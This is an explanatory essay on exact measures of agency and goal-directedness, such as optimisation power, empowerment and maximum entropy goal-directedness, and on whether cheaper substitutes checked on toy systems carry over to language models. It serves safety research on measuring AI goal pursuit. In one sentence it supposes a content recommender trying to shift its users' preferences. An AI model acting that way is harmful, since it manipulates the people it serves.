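# Intractable measures of agency, and whether substitutes tested on small systems hold at scale

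## What makes a measure intractable, and when is a substitute an approximation?

Researchers in AI safety, and in neighbouring parts of neuroscience and information theory, have proposed exact measures of how strongly a system optimises, how far it pursues a goal, and how much it works as one whole, properties that people used to describe only in words. Each measure is a formula that turns a description of a system into a number. For a toy system, which is small or simple enough for a computer to evaluate the formula exactly, that number is the ground truth. The calculation is usually infeasible for the systems that matter to safety, such as large language models.

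Suppose a safety team wants to know how goal-directed a large neural network is. The team has all of the network's weights and an exact definition of goal-directedness, such as one that scores how much better than chance an observer can predict the network's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. But the team cannot compute the score, so it computes another quantity and hopes that the two rise and fall together. The quantity the team wanted is the target measure, and the one it computes instead is a substitute. The target is intractable if every known method of computing it requires too much computation for the systems of interest.

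How far the team should trust its substitute depends a good deal on why the target was intractable, and the possible reasons are quite different. Explaining them takes a little information theory, which many of these measures already use.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy is the average uncertainty about which state a system is in. If state x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all possible states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

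Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is entropy and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two unrelated fair coins share 0 bits, while two fair coins glued together share 1 bit. Several parts can also jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose a stairwell lamp has a switch at each end, flipping either switch changes the lamp, and each switch is independently up or down with equal chance. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the positions of both give the full bit. Integrated information, the main case study below, is roughly an attempt to count the information that a whole carries and its parts do not.

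The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same states. D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)) is the average penalty, in bits per observation, for expecting Q when the truth is P. The order matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. For the nine-in-ten coin and the fair coin, it is 0.53 bits if the biased coin is the truth and 0.74 bits if the fair coin is. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence of the true joint distribution of two variables from the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

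### Four obstacles

The most common obstacle is the number of cases. A system of n binary units, parts that are either on or off, has 2^n states, and entropy is a sum over all of them. Some measures also compare the system with versions of itself cut in two, and there are 2^(n−1) − 1 such partitions. Each unit goes to one side or the other, which gives 2^n assignments. Swapping the sides changes nothing, so the number is halved, and one is subtracted for the division that leaves a side empty. Ten units give 1,024 states and 511 partitions, or 115,974 partitions if the measure allows any number of parts. Fifty units give about 10^15 states and 5.6 × 10^14 partitions into two parts. At a billion cases a second, a computer would get through the fifty-unit states in thirteen days, but checking every two-part partition in every state would take about twenty trillion years. A machine a thousand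 times faster could do this full check for only about five more units in the same time.

A shortage of data is a separate problem, which more computing power cannot solve. It arises when researchers have only a recording of a system's behaviour and don't know the rule by which it moves from state to state. The obvious way to estimate entropy is to count how often each state occurs, but with N observations the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits. Fifty independent fair coins have an entropy of 50 bits, yet a million observations of them will yield an estimate of at most 20. Estimating transitions requires even more data. Seeing every possible pair of successive states of twenty binary units just once takes at least 2^40 observations, or about 35 years of recording at a thousand observations a second.

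Some quantities are clearly defined, but no algorithm can compute them. The standard example is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Suppose a program could compute it for every string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a threshold set far above that program's own length. But no program that short can print a string that complex, so no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, on any computer or with any budget. A file compressor does give an upper limit, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original, but it doesn't show how far the true value is below that limit.

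Finally, the target may have no value at all for the system in question unless somebody changes the definition or the model. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, make this objection to applying integrated information to brains. The formula needs the probability of each next state given only the present state, and for a system with memory that probability has no unique value. For example, suppose a light repeats the pattern on, on, off, off. When it is on, its next state depends on whether it has just come on, so the probability that it stays on depends on what one assumes about its past. Barrett and colleagues point out that brain activity, as usually modelled, has this kind of memory. They also object that the formula starts by assuming all states are equally likely, because no such uniform distribution exists for a continuous quantity with no hard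 limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

### What a proof of hardness assumes

A large number of cases rules out checking each one, but a faster method may exist. A satnav finds the shortest route across a country in a moment, although the number of possible routes is astronomical. "Intractable" therefore usually means that nobody knows a fast method. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

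Computer scientists place this problem in the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are NP-hard, including the friendship puzzle. Whether P equals NP remains an open question. Most specialists think it doesn't, partly because so many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for an NP-hard problem, though Gasarch acknowledges in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this is "not mathematical evidence".

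*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that a problem relevant to AI safety is NP-hard. Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a neural network that accounts for some behaviour. In the paper's version, the task is to find at most u neurons that reproduce a given network's output on a given input by themselves. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work on all possible inputs, and it remains hard even for shallow networks. The paper also rules out fast algorithms guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible size, or arbitrarily close to it in proportion.

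The proofs rest on two conjectures, which Adolfi and colleagues state in their appendix. The first is that P differs from NP. The second, FPT ≠ W[1], is a finer version of the same idea, that some problems stay hard even if a chosen feature, such as the depth of the network, is small. Proving that a problem is at least as hard as every problem in a class requires neither conjecture, but concluding that it therefore has no fast method does require one.

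The results also concern the worst case. Trained networks might have some internal regularity that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility, but think the evidence so far is against it. They also discuss a popular method that deletes components one at a time and keeps each deletion that barely changes the behaviour. The method runs fast, so it is unlikely to be solving the hard problem. It is well suited to an easier one, finding a circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, however many superfluous neurons the circuit contains. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem can be solved quickly. The resulting circuit serves in some respects as an answer to the original question, but a user who assumes it is minimal has confused the two problems.

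### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Conjectures about hardness can turn out false, as a prominent one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, recently did. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999 for the problem 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three things to hold. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, a better algorithm could take fewer, but every algorithm would still need 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, made a similar claim for longer conditions. Many results on the hardness of other problems assumed one or the other. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like SETH, but that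 a disproof in the near future was unlikely.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a multiple of n·(log log n)/√(log n), times a polynomial factor. The fraction multiplying n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm without human input. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs.

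This changes very little for anyone hoping to compute an intractable measure. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every setting for inputs below 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will beat the solvers already in practical use. The result also doesn't extend to the rest of NP. For example, the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^n steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis no longer support their conclusions, but Computational Complexity stresses that those conclusions may still be correct.

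The circuit-discovery proofs are slightly less secure because they assume both P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. The new algorithm leaves P ≠ NP open. It does not refute FPT ≠ W[1] either, but that conjecture has lost the support of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would have implied it.

One lower bound on running time doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP. If the input to a measure is a transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of each next state from each present state, then the matrix for n binary units has 2^n rows, and a program that must read every row takes at least 2^n steps. One way to try to avoid this is to start from something more compact, such as the network's wiring, and exploit its structure without writing out the matrix, but whether this works depends on the measure.

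Other hardness conjectures, by contrast, have been proved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. They showed that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n-by-n table in a number of steps polynomial in n. The permanent is a sum over the table's entries, with a formula much like the determinant's. A fast method of this kind had previously only been unknown, and the proofs now rule it out. However, they show only that the number of steps must be a little above polynomial, while the best known method takes about 2^n steps.

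### Approximations and proxies

When a measure is intractable, the usefulness of a substitute depends on how the two are related. Barrett and colleagues distinguish approximations from proxies, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and there is a known limit on how far apart they can be. A substitute that fails either condition is a proxy. Their example of an approximation is a rocket's path calculated with Newton's theory of gravitation. General relativity gives a more accurate path, and physicists can state how far the Newtonian one will stray from it. Their example of a proxy is gross domestic product as an indicator of the standard of living. Economists use it because it is practical and gives some information, but no formula connects it to any index of wellbeing, even in theory.

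Computer scientists routinely bound the distance to a number that they cannot feasibly compute. Suppose a museum director wants to post as few guards as possible at corridor junctions, with a guard at one end or the other of every corridor. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard. A simple procedure is to pick any unguarded corridor, post a guard at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. No two of the chosen corridors share a junction, so any arrangement needs at least one guard for each of them. The director therefore knows that the procedure uses at most twice the minimum, without knowing the minimum. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that no fast method can guarantee any fixed factor below two for this problem, unless P equals NP.

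Whether a number is an approximation or a proxy depends on what it stands in for. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict a second signal, beyond what can be predicted from the second signal's own past. Researchers estimate it from scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and Barrett and colleagues count such an estimate as an approximation to the transfer entropy between the two recorded signals. However accurate, the same estimate is only a proxy for the flow of information between the two regions of cortex underneath, because no mathematical link connects the scalp signal to what the neurons store or send.

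Their criterion is good but needs some qualification. In favour of the transfer entropy estimate, they cite its convergence on the true value with unlimited data, provided the statistics of the signals do not drift. Convergence is a weaker property than a bound, because an estimator can converge and still be badly wrong on any recording that a laboratory will ever make. A finite recording therefore needs its own error estimate. A bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. For example, the entropy of fifty binary units lies between 0 and 50 bits, so always answering 25 bits is never wrong by more than 25 bits, and that answer technically meets the definition of an approximation. A user needs a bound smaller than the differences that matter to the decision.

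Whether a measure can be approximated depends on why it is intractable. If there are too many cases to check or too little data, a good approximation may exist, and finding one is a mathematical problem, though the results for circuit discovery are discouraging. No algorithm can approximate Kolmogorov complexity to within any fixed error for all strings, by nearly the same argument that shows none can compute it exactly. If a measure is undefined for a system, an error bound is meaningless. Barrett and colleagues argue on these grounds that every value given so far for the integrated information of a real brain is a proxy.

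### Checking a proxy by correlation

Calling a substitute a proxy means only that nobody has shown how accurate it is, so it may still be accurate. Researchers usually gather evidence by computing both the proxy and the target on a collection of toy systems, where the target's true value is available, and reporting how well they agree as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1.

Linear correlation (Pearson's coefficient) measures how close the paired values come to lying on a straight line. Rank correlation (Spearman's) compares only the order in which the two measures place the systems. Suppose the target takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five systems and the proxy takes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is identical, while the linear correlation is 0.76. This proxy would be perfect for deciding which of two networks is more goal-directed. It could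 not be used to decide whether a network exceeds a limit set in units of the target, unless someone knew how to convert one scale into the other. Even a perfect linear correlation does not remove the need for conversion, since a proxy that is always ten times too large has one.

A proxy can also correlate highly with the original measure and still misrank individual systems. Suppose a proxy ranks ten systems correctly except that it swaps the first and fourth. The rank correlation is still 0.89, which most papers would report as strong agreement, but the proxy ranks the system that pursues its goal hardest fourth.

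## Which measures of agency and optimisation have been proposed, and why are they hard to compute?

Checking a proxy in this way requires an exact measure to compare it with. Researchers have proposed several exact measures of agency and optimisation, based on quite different ideas of what an agent is. Their calculations also become intractable at different steps, which affects what kind of substitute is possible.

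### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested measuring how small a target a process hits. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by how much the process prefers them, then finds what share of them are at least as good as the outcome it achieved:

OP = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / number of all outcomes)

Suppose a robot wants as many as possible of ten switches to be on. If it turns them all on, only one of the 1,024 possible settings is that good, so the robot's optimisation power is 10 bits. If it leaves one switch off, eleven settings are at least as good and the score falls to 6.5 bits. If it turns on only five, a typical result of setting each switch by a coin flip, the score is 0.7 bits. If some outcomes would be likelier than others without the robot, the score is based on the total probability of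 the outcomes that are at least as good, rather than their number.

Counting is easy here because a formula gives the number of settings with nine or more switches on. Most real problems have no such formula, but an observer can draw outcomes at random and see how often one does at least as well as the one achieved. This happens about once in a thousand draws for a 10-bit outcome, but about once in 10^12 for a 40-bit outcome. If each draw takes a one-second simulation, the 40-bit case needs about 35,000 years on average for a single success, and every further bit doubles the wait. Stopping early gives only a lower bound. A billion draws without a success show, with 95% confidence, that the optimisation power is above 28 bits, but not how far above. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody will calculate exact values for most real problems, and offers the measure as a "gold standard" for judging more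 practical methods.

Even an exact value may not be the quantity a safety team wants. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce one. In the other, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so the score is lower, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the task with identical bits would be harder for someone who could only submit random guesses, and that human impressions of difficulty are a more complicated quantity. This defends the definition, but a trivial program can still earn a very high score. Another commenter pointed out that the set of possible outcomes is often unlimited, as in a search for the shortest program that performs some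 task. The share of outcomes that qualify then can't be calculated until somebody assigns a probability to every program.

The formula also requires the observer to know what the process prefers. Any string of thirty coin flips looks like a remarkable success if the observer assumes that exact string was the goal. Yudkowsky proposes that an observer attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the description of its behaviour, even after counting the words needed to state the goal.

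### Goal-seeking and mechanical explanations

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a similar idea into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by physics and others by beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not help, because one must then explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe by its goal, which fits in a sentence, than by its mechanism, which takes a vast list of numbers.

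The calculation compares two averages. M_d is the probability that mechanical rules give to the observed actions, averaged over all the rules under consideration, with more weight on those that seemed more plausible beforehand. M_g is the same average over goals, on the assumption that an agent usually takes a best action for its goal and occasionally slips. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

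P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

If the behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10 under the goals and 1 in 1,000 under the mechanical rules, the system is an agent with probability 99%.

The average over mechanical rules is the hardest step to compute. Ideally it would include every rule that a computer could follow, with weight 2^(−ℓ) for a rule whose program is ℓ bits long. No algorithm can compute this average, known as Solomonoff's prior, for reasons similar to those that make Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable. Including every rule would also make mechanical and goal-based descriptions harder to distinguish, because a mechanical rule can contain a general-purpose planner together with a goal. The mechanical description of any agent is therefore longer than the goal-based one by at most the length of the planner.

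An alternative called the speed prior is computable because it also penalises programs that take a long time to run. But the penalty then counts the time spent on planning in mechanical explanations and not in goal-based ones, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for example 2^(−2ℓ). This seems reasonable, though the theory doesn't determine how heavy the penalty should be.

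The experiments replaced the ideal average with an average over a small family of rules. A triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each mechanical rule chooses a move based on the previous move and the kind of square ahead, which gives 24 situations and about 3 × 10^14 deterministic rules. A formula computes the average over the whole family, including rules with some randomness, without listing every rule. The only possible goals are the four balloons.

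The results mostly fit intuition. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They rose to about 98,000 to 1 when it took a clumsy 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach.

Another trajectory shows how much the result depends on the chosen family of explanations. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. When agents were restricted to a single goal, the reported likelihoods favoured a device over an agent by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the likelihoods for the same moves favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one. Both calculations are exact for their own family of explanations, but they are only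 proxies for the ideal calculation.

### Does the system adapt?

A system can also do the right thing by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A method that considers only behaviour may count the rock as an agent. The paper proposes testing instead whether a system would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

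The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

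A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up. Changes in the ice then stop affecting the mouse's choices, which shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

To automate such tests, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable responds to its causes. In the example, one mechanism variable sets how slippery the ice is and another sets the mouse's rule for choosing. Their algorithm tests each pair of variables for a causal link by varying one and checking whether the other changes while all variables outside the pair are held fixed. A single comparison may be enough to find a link, but to rule one out, the algorithm must repeat the check for every combination of values the fixed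 variables can take.

This can take about ten million experimental conditions (20 × 2^19) with twenty yes-or-no variables, and about 3 × 10^16 with fifty. Mechanism variables add to the number because each of their values is a whole rule. A decision based on five yes-or-no inputs has 2^32 possible deterministic rules, about 4.3 billion, and the proof that the method identifies agents correctly assumes that experimenters can impose any rule. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods of finding causal links, which usually require extra assumptions.

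Each experimental condition can also require a lot of computation on its own, because the system needs time to adapt. A policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, usually stays fixed after reinforcement learning ends, so it will not adapt to a change in the world unless somebody retrains it. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent and generally don't count the finished policy as one. For a large neural network, each condition could then require another training run. A human subject needs no retraining because an experimenter can explain what has changed. Describing the change in a language model's instructions might also work, but the experiment would then test the model's response to a description of the change.

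The method returns a yes or a no for each variable, and the answer depends on which variables the experimenter included in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, for example, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as what the mouse values.

### Empowerment

Some researchers measure how much a system could do, whatever its goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Its empowerment is the channel capacity of that connection, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can produce:

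E = max I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n}), with the maximum over all probability distributions p(aⁿ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S_{t+n} is what the agent senses n steps later. Suppose an agent can see a lamp and has two buttons, one that turns it on and one that turns it off. If the buttons always work, the agent's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. It is zero if the buttons have no effect on the lamp or the agent cannot see it.

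Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew to explain the motivation for the measure. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because having options is useful. Empowerment counts these options, but does not measure whether the agent uses them or pursues any goal. Some definitions of agency therefore combine it with other components. For example, Kapelko (2026) combines it with curiosity in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*.

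*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that, without noise, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can bring about. For example, a robot on an open grid might sense which square it is on and, at each step, either stay put or move in one of four directions. In four steps it can reach 41 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 41, or 5.4 bits. In twenty steps it can reach 841 squares, which gives 9.7 bits. There are 625 possible action sequences for four steps and 95 trillion for twenty, but a computer doesn't have to go through them, because it can extend the set of reachable squares one step at a time.

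This shortcut doesn't work when there is noise, because different action sequences can then lead to the same result. Instead, the calculation requires finding the probabilities of the sequences that maximise the mutual information between the sequence chosen and the resulting sensor state. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, uses a table with a row for every action sequence and a column for every sensor state. It adjusts the probabilities until the mutual information stops rising. For the robot, each additional step multiplies the number of rows by five.

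*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes calculating empowerment exactly as intractable beyond a certain horizon, and *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) does so only for small channels. One workaround is to keep only the most useful action sequences. This can underestimate the agent's empowerment but not overestimate it, because it only removes options. No general algorithm exists for continuous sensors and actions, so researchers rely on random sampling or simplified models of the noise.

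### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the measure closest to the safety team's question of how strongly a system pursues a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, and score a system by how well a goal predicts its actions. They designed MEG partly in response to *Discovering Agents*, because they wanted a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no, and because they thought the choice of which variables count as mechanisms was arbitrary. The same mouse passes the earlier test only if the modeller includes the mechanism variables in the model.

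To see how well a goal predicts behaviour, an observer needs to know what an agent with that goal would do. It would be a mistake to assume perfect choices, because clumsy agents have goals too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. In a single decision, these policies have the form

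π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the agent observes, d is an action, and E[U | d, s] is the utility it can expect from that action. The sum runs over all available actions. Such a policy is called soft-optimal, and β is its rationality parameter. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best action, and a negative β favours the worst.

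For a policy π and a utility function U, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, D is the action it takes, and |D| is the number of actions available. For each decision, the observer takes the logarithm of the probability that the soft-optimal policy assigns to the agent's action and subtracts the logarithm of its probability under a uniform random guess. The observer then averages the total over the agent's behaviour and chooses the β that gives the highest average. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

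Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Going towards the cheese always reaches it, which is worth +1, and missing it is worth −1. A soft-optimal mouse goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. With that β, the soft-optimal model assigns the real mouse's moves an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19 nats.

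No other β does better. With β = 1, the observer expects the mouse to succeed 88% of the time, which is too confident, and the gain over guessing drops to 0.17 nats. With an infinite β, the observer rules out mistakes, so a single mistake makes the score minus infinity. An infinite β is right for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, and MEG then reaches 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 28% of that maximum.

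A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 nats, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this positive score because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They note that anyone who prefers a negative score can add a minus sign.

Choosing the best β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If the cheese is worth twice as much, the best β halves and the score stays the same. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities alone would raise the average log-probability for the mouse that always succeeds from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG is also zero for any goal that the agent's actions cannot affect.

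The goal-directedness score depends on the size of the task. Its maximum for n decisions with k actions each is n ln k, so a mediocre policy in a long task can outscore a perfect one in a short task. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal and not acting at random. Under this interpretation, longer tasks allow higher scores because they can provide more evidence, but comparing the scores of systems in different tasks could easily mislead.

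### How the algorithms find MEG

Most tasks involve a series of decisions, so a good model of an agent must take later consequences into account. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. They find soft-optimal policies by working backwards from the last decision:

Q_t(d | s) = E [ U_t + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′)) ]

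Q_t is the value of action d in state s at step t, s′ is the next state, and U_t is the utility received at that step. For the final decision, Q is the expected utility. The logarithmic term is a softened version of the value of the best next action, and it converges to that value as β grows. Replacing the expected utility with Q in the earlier formula for π_β gives the policy.

If the utility function is known, the algorithm only has to find β. It starts with a guess for β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares that policy's average utility with the real policy's. It raises β if the real policy's average is higher and lowers β if it is lower. The mouse with an 80% success rate has an average utility of 0.6. A soft-optimal mouse averages 0 when β is 0, 0.76 when β is 1, and 0.6 when β is ln 2, so the search ends at ln 2. The score, as a function of β, has no lesser peaks where the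 search could get stuck, so on a toy system the algorithm can get as close to the exact value as the user wants.

Often nobody knows which goal to test. For example, a content recommender might be trying to change its users' preferences, but we may not know in which direction. MEG for an unknown goal is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. For the mouse, there are effectively three candidates: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent. Larger problems have infinitely many, so MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights together with β.

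This search may stop at a local maximum, so its result is a lower bound on how goal-directed the system is with respect to the chosen class. A better search might find a goal that explains the system's behaviour better. The n ln k maximum limits the error, though often too loosely to be useful.

### The CliffWorld tests

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal square gives +10, the cliff squares −10 and every other square −1. The network that represented unknown utility functions had one hidden layer of 256 units, and the experiments ran on a laptop.

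In one experiment, policies were made progressively worse by mixing in random actions. As expected, MEG fell both for the true reward and for the best utility function that the search found. With 10% random actions, the scores were 2.4 and 26.1 nats respectively. They fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at 50%, and both were below 0.1 at 90%.

The large gap at the start is surprising because the policy pursued the true reward nine-tenths of the time. It probably arises because a soft-optimal agent often makes mistakes that lose little reward and rarely makes ones that lose a lot, while these policies made both equally often. A few steps towards the cliff would then make the true reward a poor predictor at any high β. If so, MEG can be low for a competent agent with a known goal because its mistakes don't follow the soft-optimal pattern.

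The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier, by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four:

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward (nats) | MEG, unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MEG for the true reward roughly halved, although it rose slightly from three squares to four. When many policies can reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. MEG for an unknown utility stayed high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal, and a utility function that rewards only those nearby squares predicts the policy's moves better than the true reward does.

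The row for a single goal square also provides a rare check on the search. The highest score over all utility functions cannot be lower than the score for any one of them. If the network can represent the true reward, which seems likely with only forty squares, the correct value for an unknown utility is at least 37.8 nats. The search found 34.3 on average, which is at least about 9% too low. This error is modest, but it could be checked only because the true reward was known and its score could be computed exactly.

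### What limits MEG

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. The backward calculation covers every state and action, and the algorithm repeats it each time β or the utility function changes. This is feasible in CliffWorld, which has forty squares. For a language model, the state would include the text so far. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), there are about 10^470 possible texts of just 100 tokens. Researchers could estimate the values from samples instead, but the result would be only an approximate lower bound, because sampling error could push it above the true value. Work on language models has so far relied on other substitutes.

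The calculation also requires access to the system's environment. Recordings of the agent's behaviour are enough to estimate how well a given policy predicts its actions, but finding the soft-optimal policies requires trying other policies and observing what happens. A safety team could do this in a simulator, but not with a log of conversations alone.

MEG also depends on which variables the observer chooses, and more computing power would not help with that choice. Every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. So MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system is trying to influence, MEG may be misleadingly low. The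 score can also change if the observer records a variable in finer detail. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

One theorem makes the choice a little easier. If an agent's actions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. Someone who suspects that a system is planning for next week can therefore look for signs in how it affects the state of the world tomorrow, provided that tomorrow's state includes everything through which the system could affect next week.

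MEG also describes a policy only in the situations it meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may get completely different scores if that move sends them to different parts of the environment, even though they would act alike if put in the same place. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may also fail in new ones, because the system was pursuing something else that was only correlated with it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and measuring again, much as Kenton and colleagues do, to see which goals still predict the system's behaviour. They leave this to future work, and it would mean repeating the whole calculation for every change.

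## What stands in for these measures on language models, and has it been checked?

A language model acts by writing text, and nobody can list all the texts it might write or everything that might follow from them. Researchers therefore measure agency in these models with substitutes that they can compute from training runs, task scores, internal activity or recordings of behaviour. The obvious way to test a substitute is to compute it and the measure it replaces on the same toy system. Of the four main substitutes, only the one for empowerment has been tested in anything close to this way.

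### From toy policies to LLaMA

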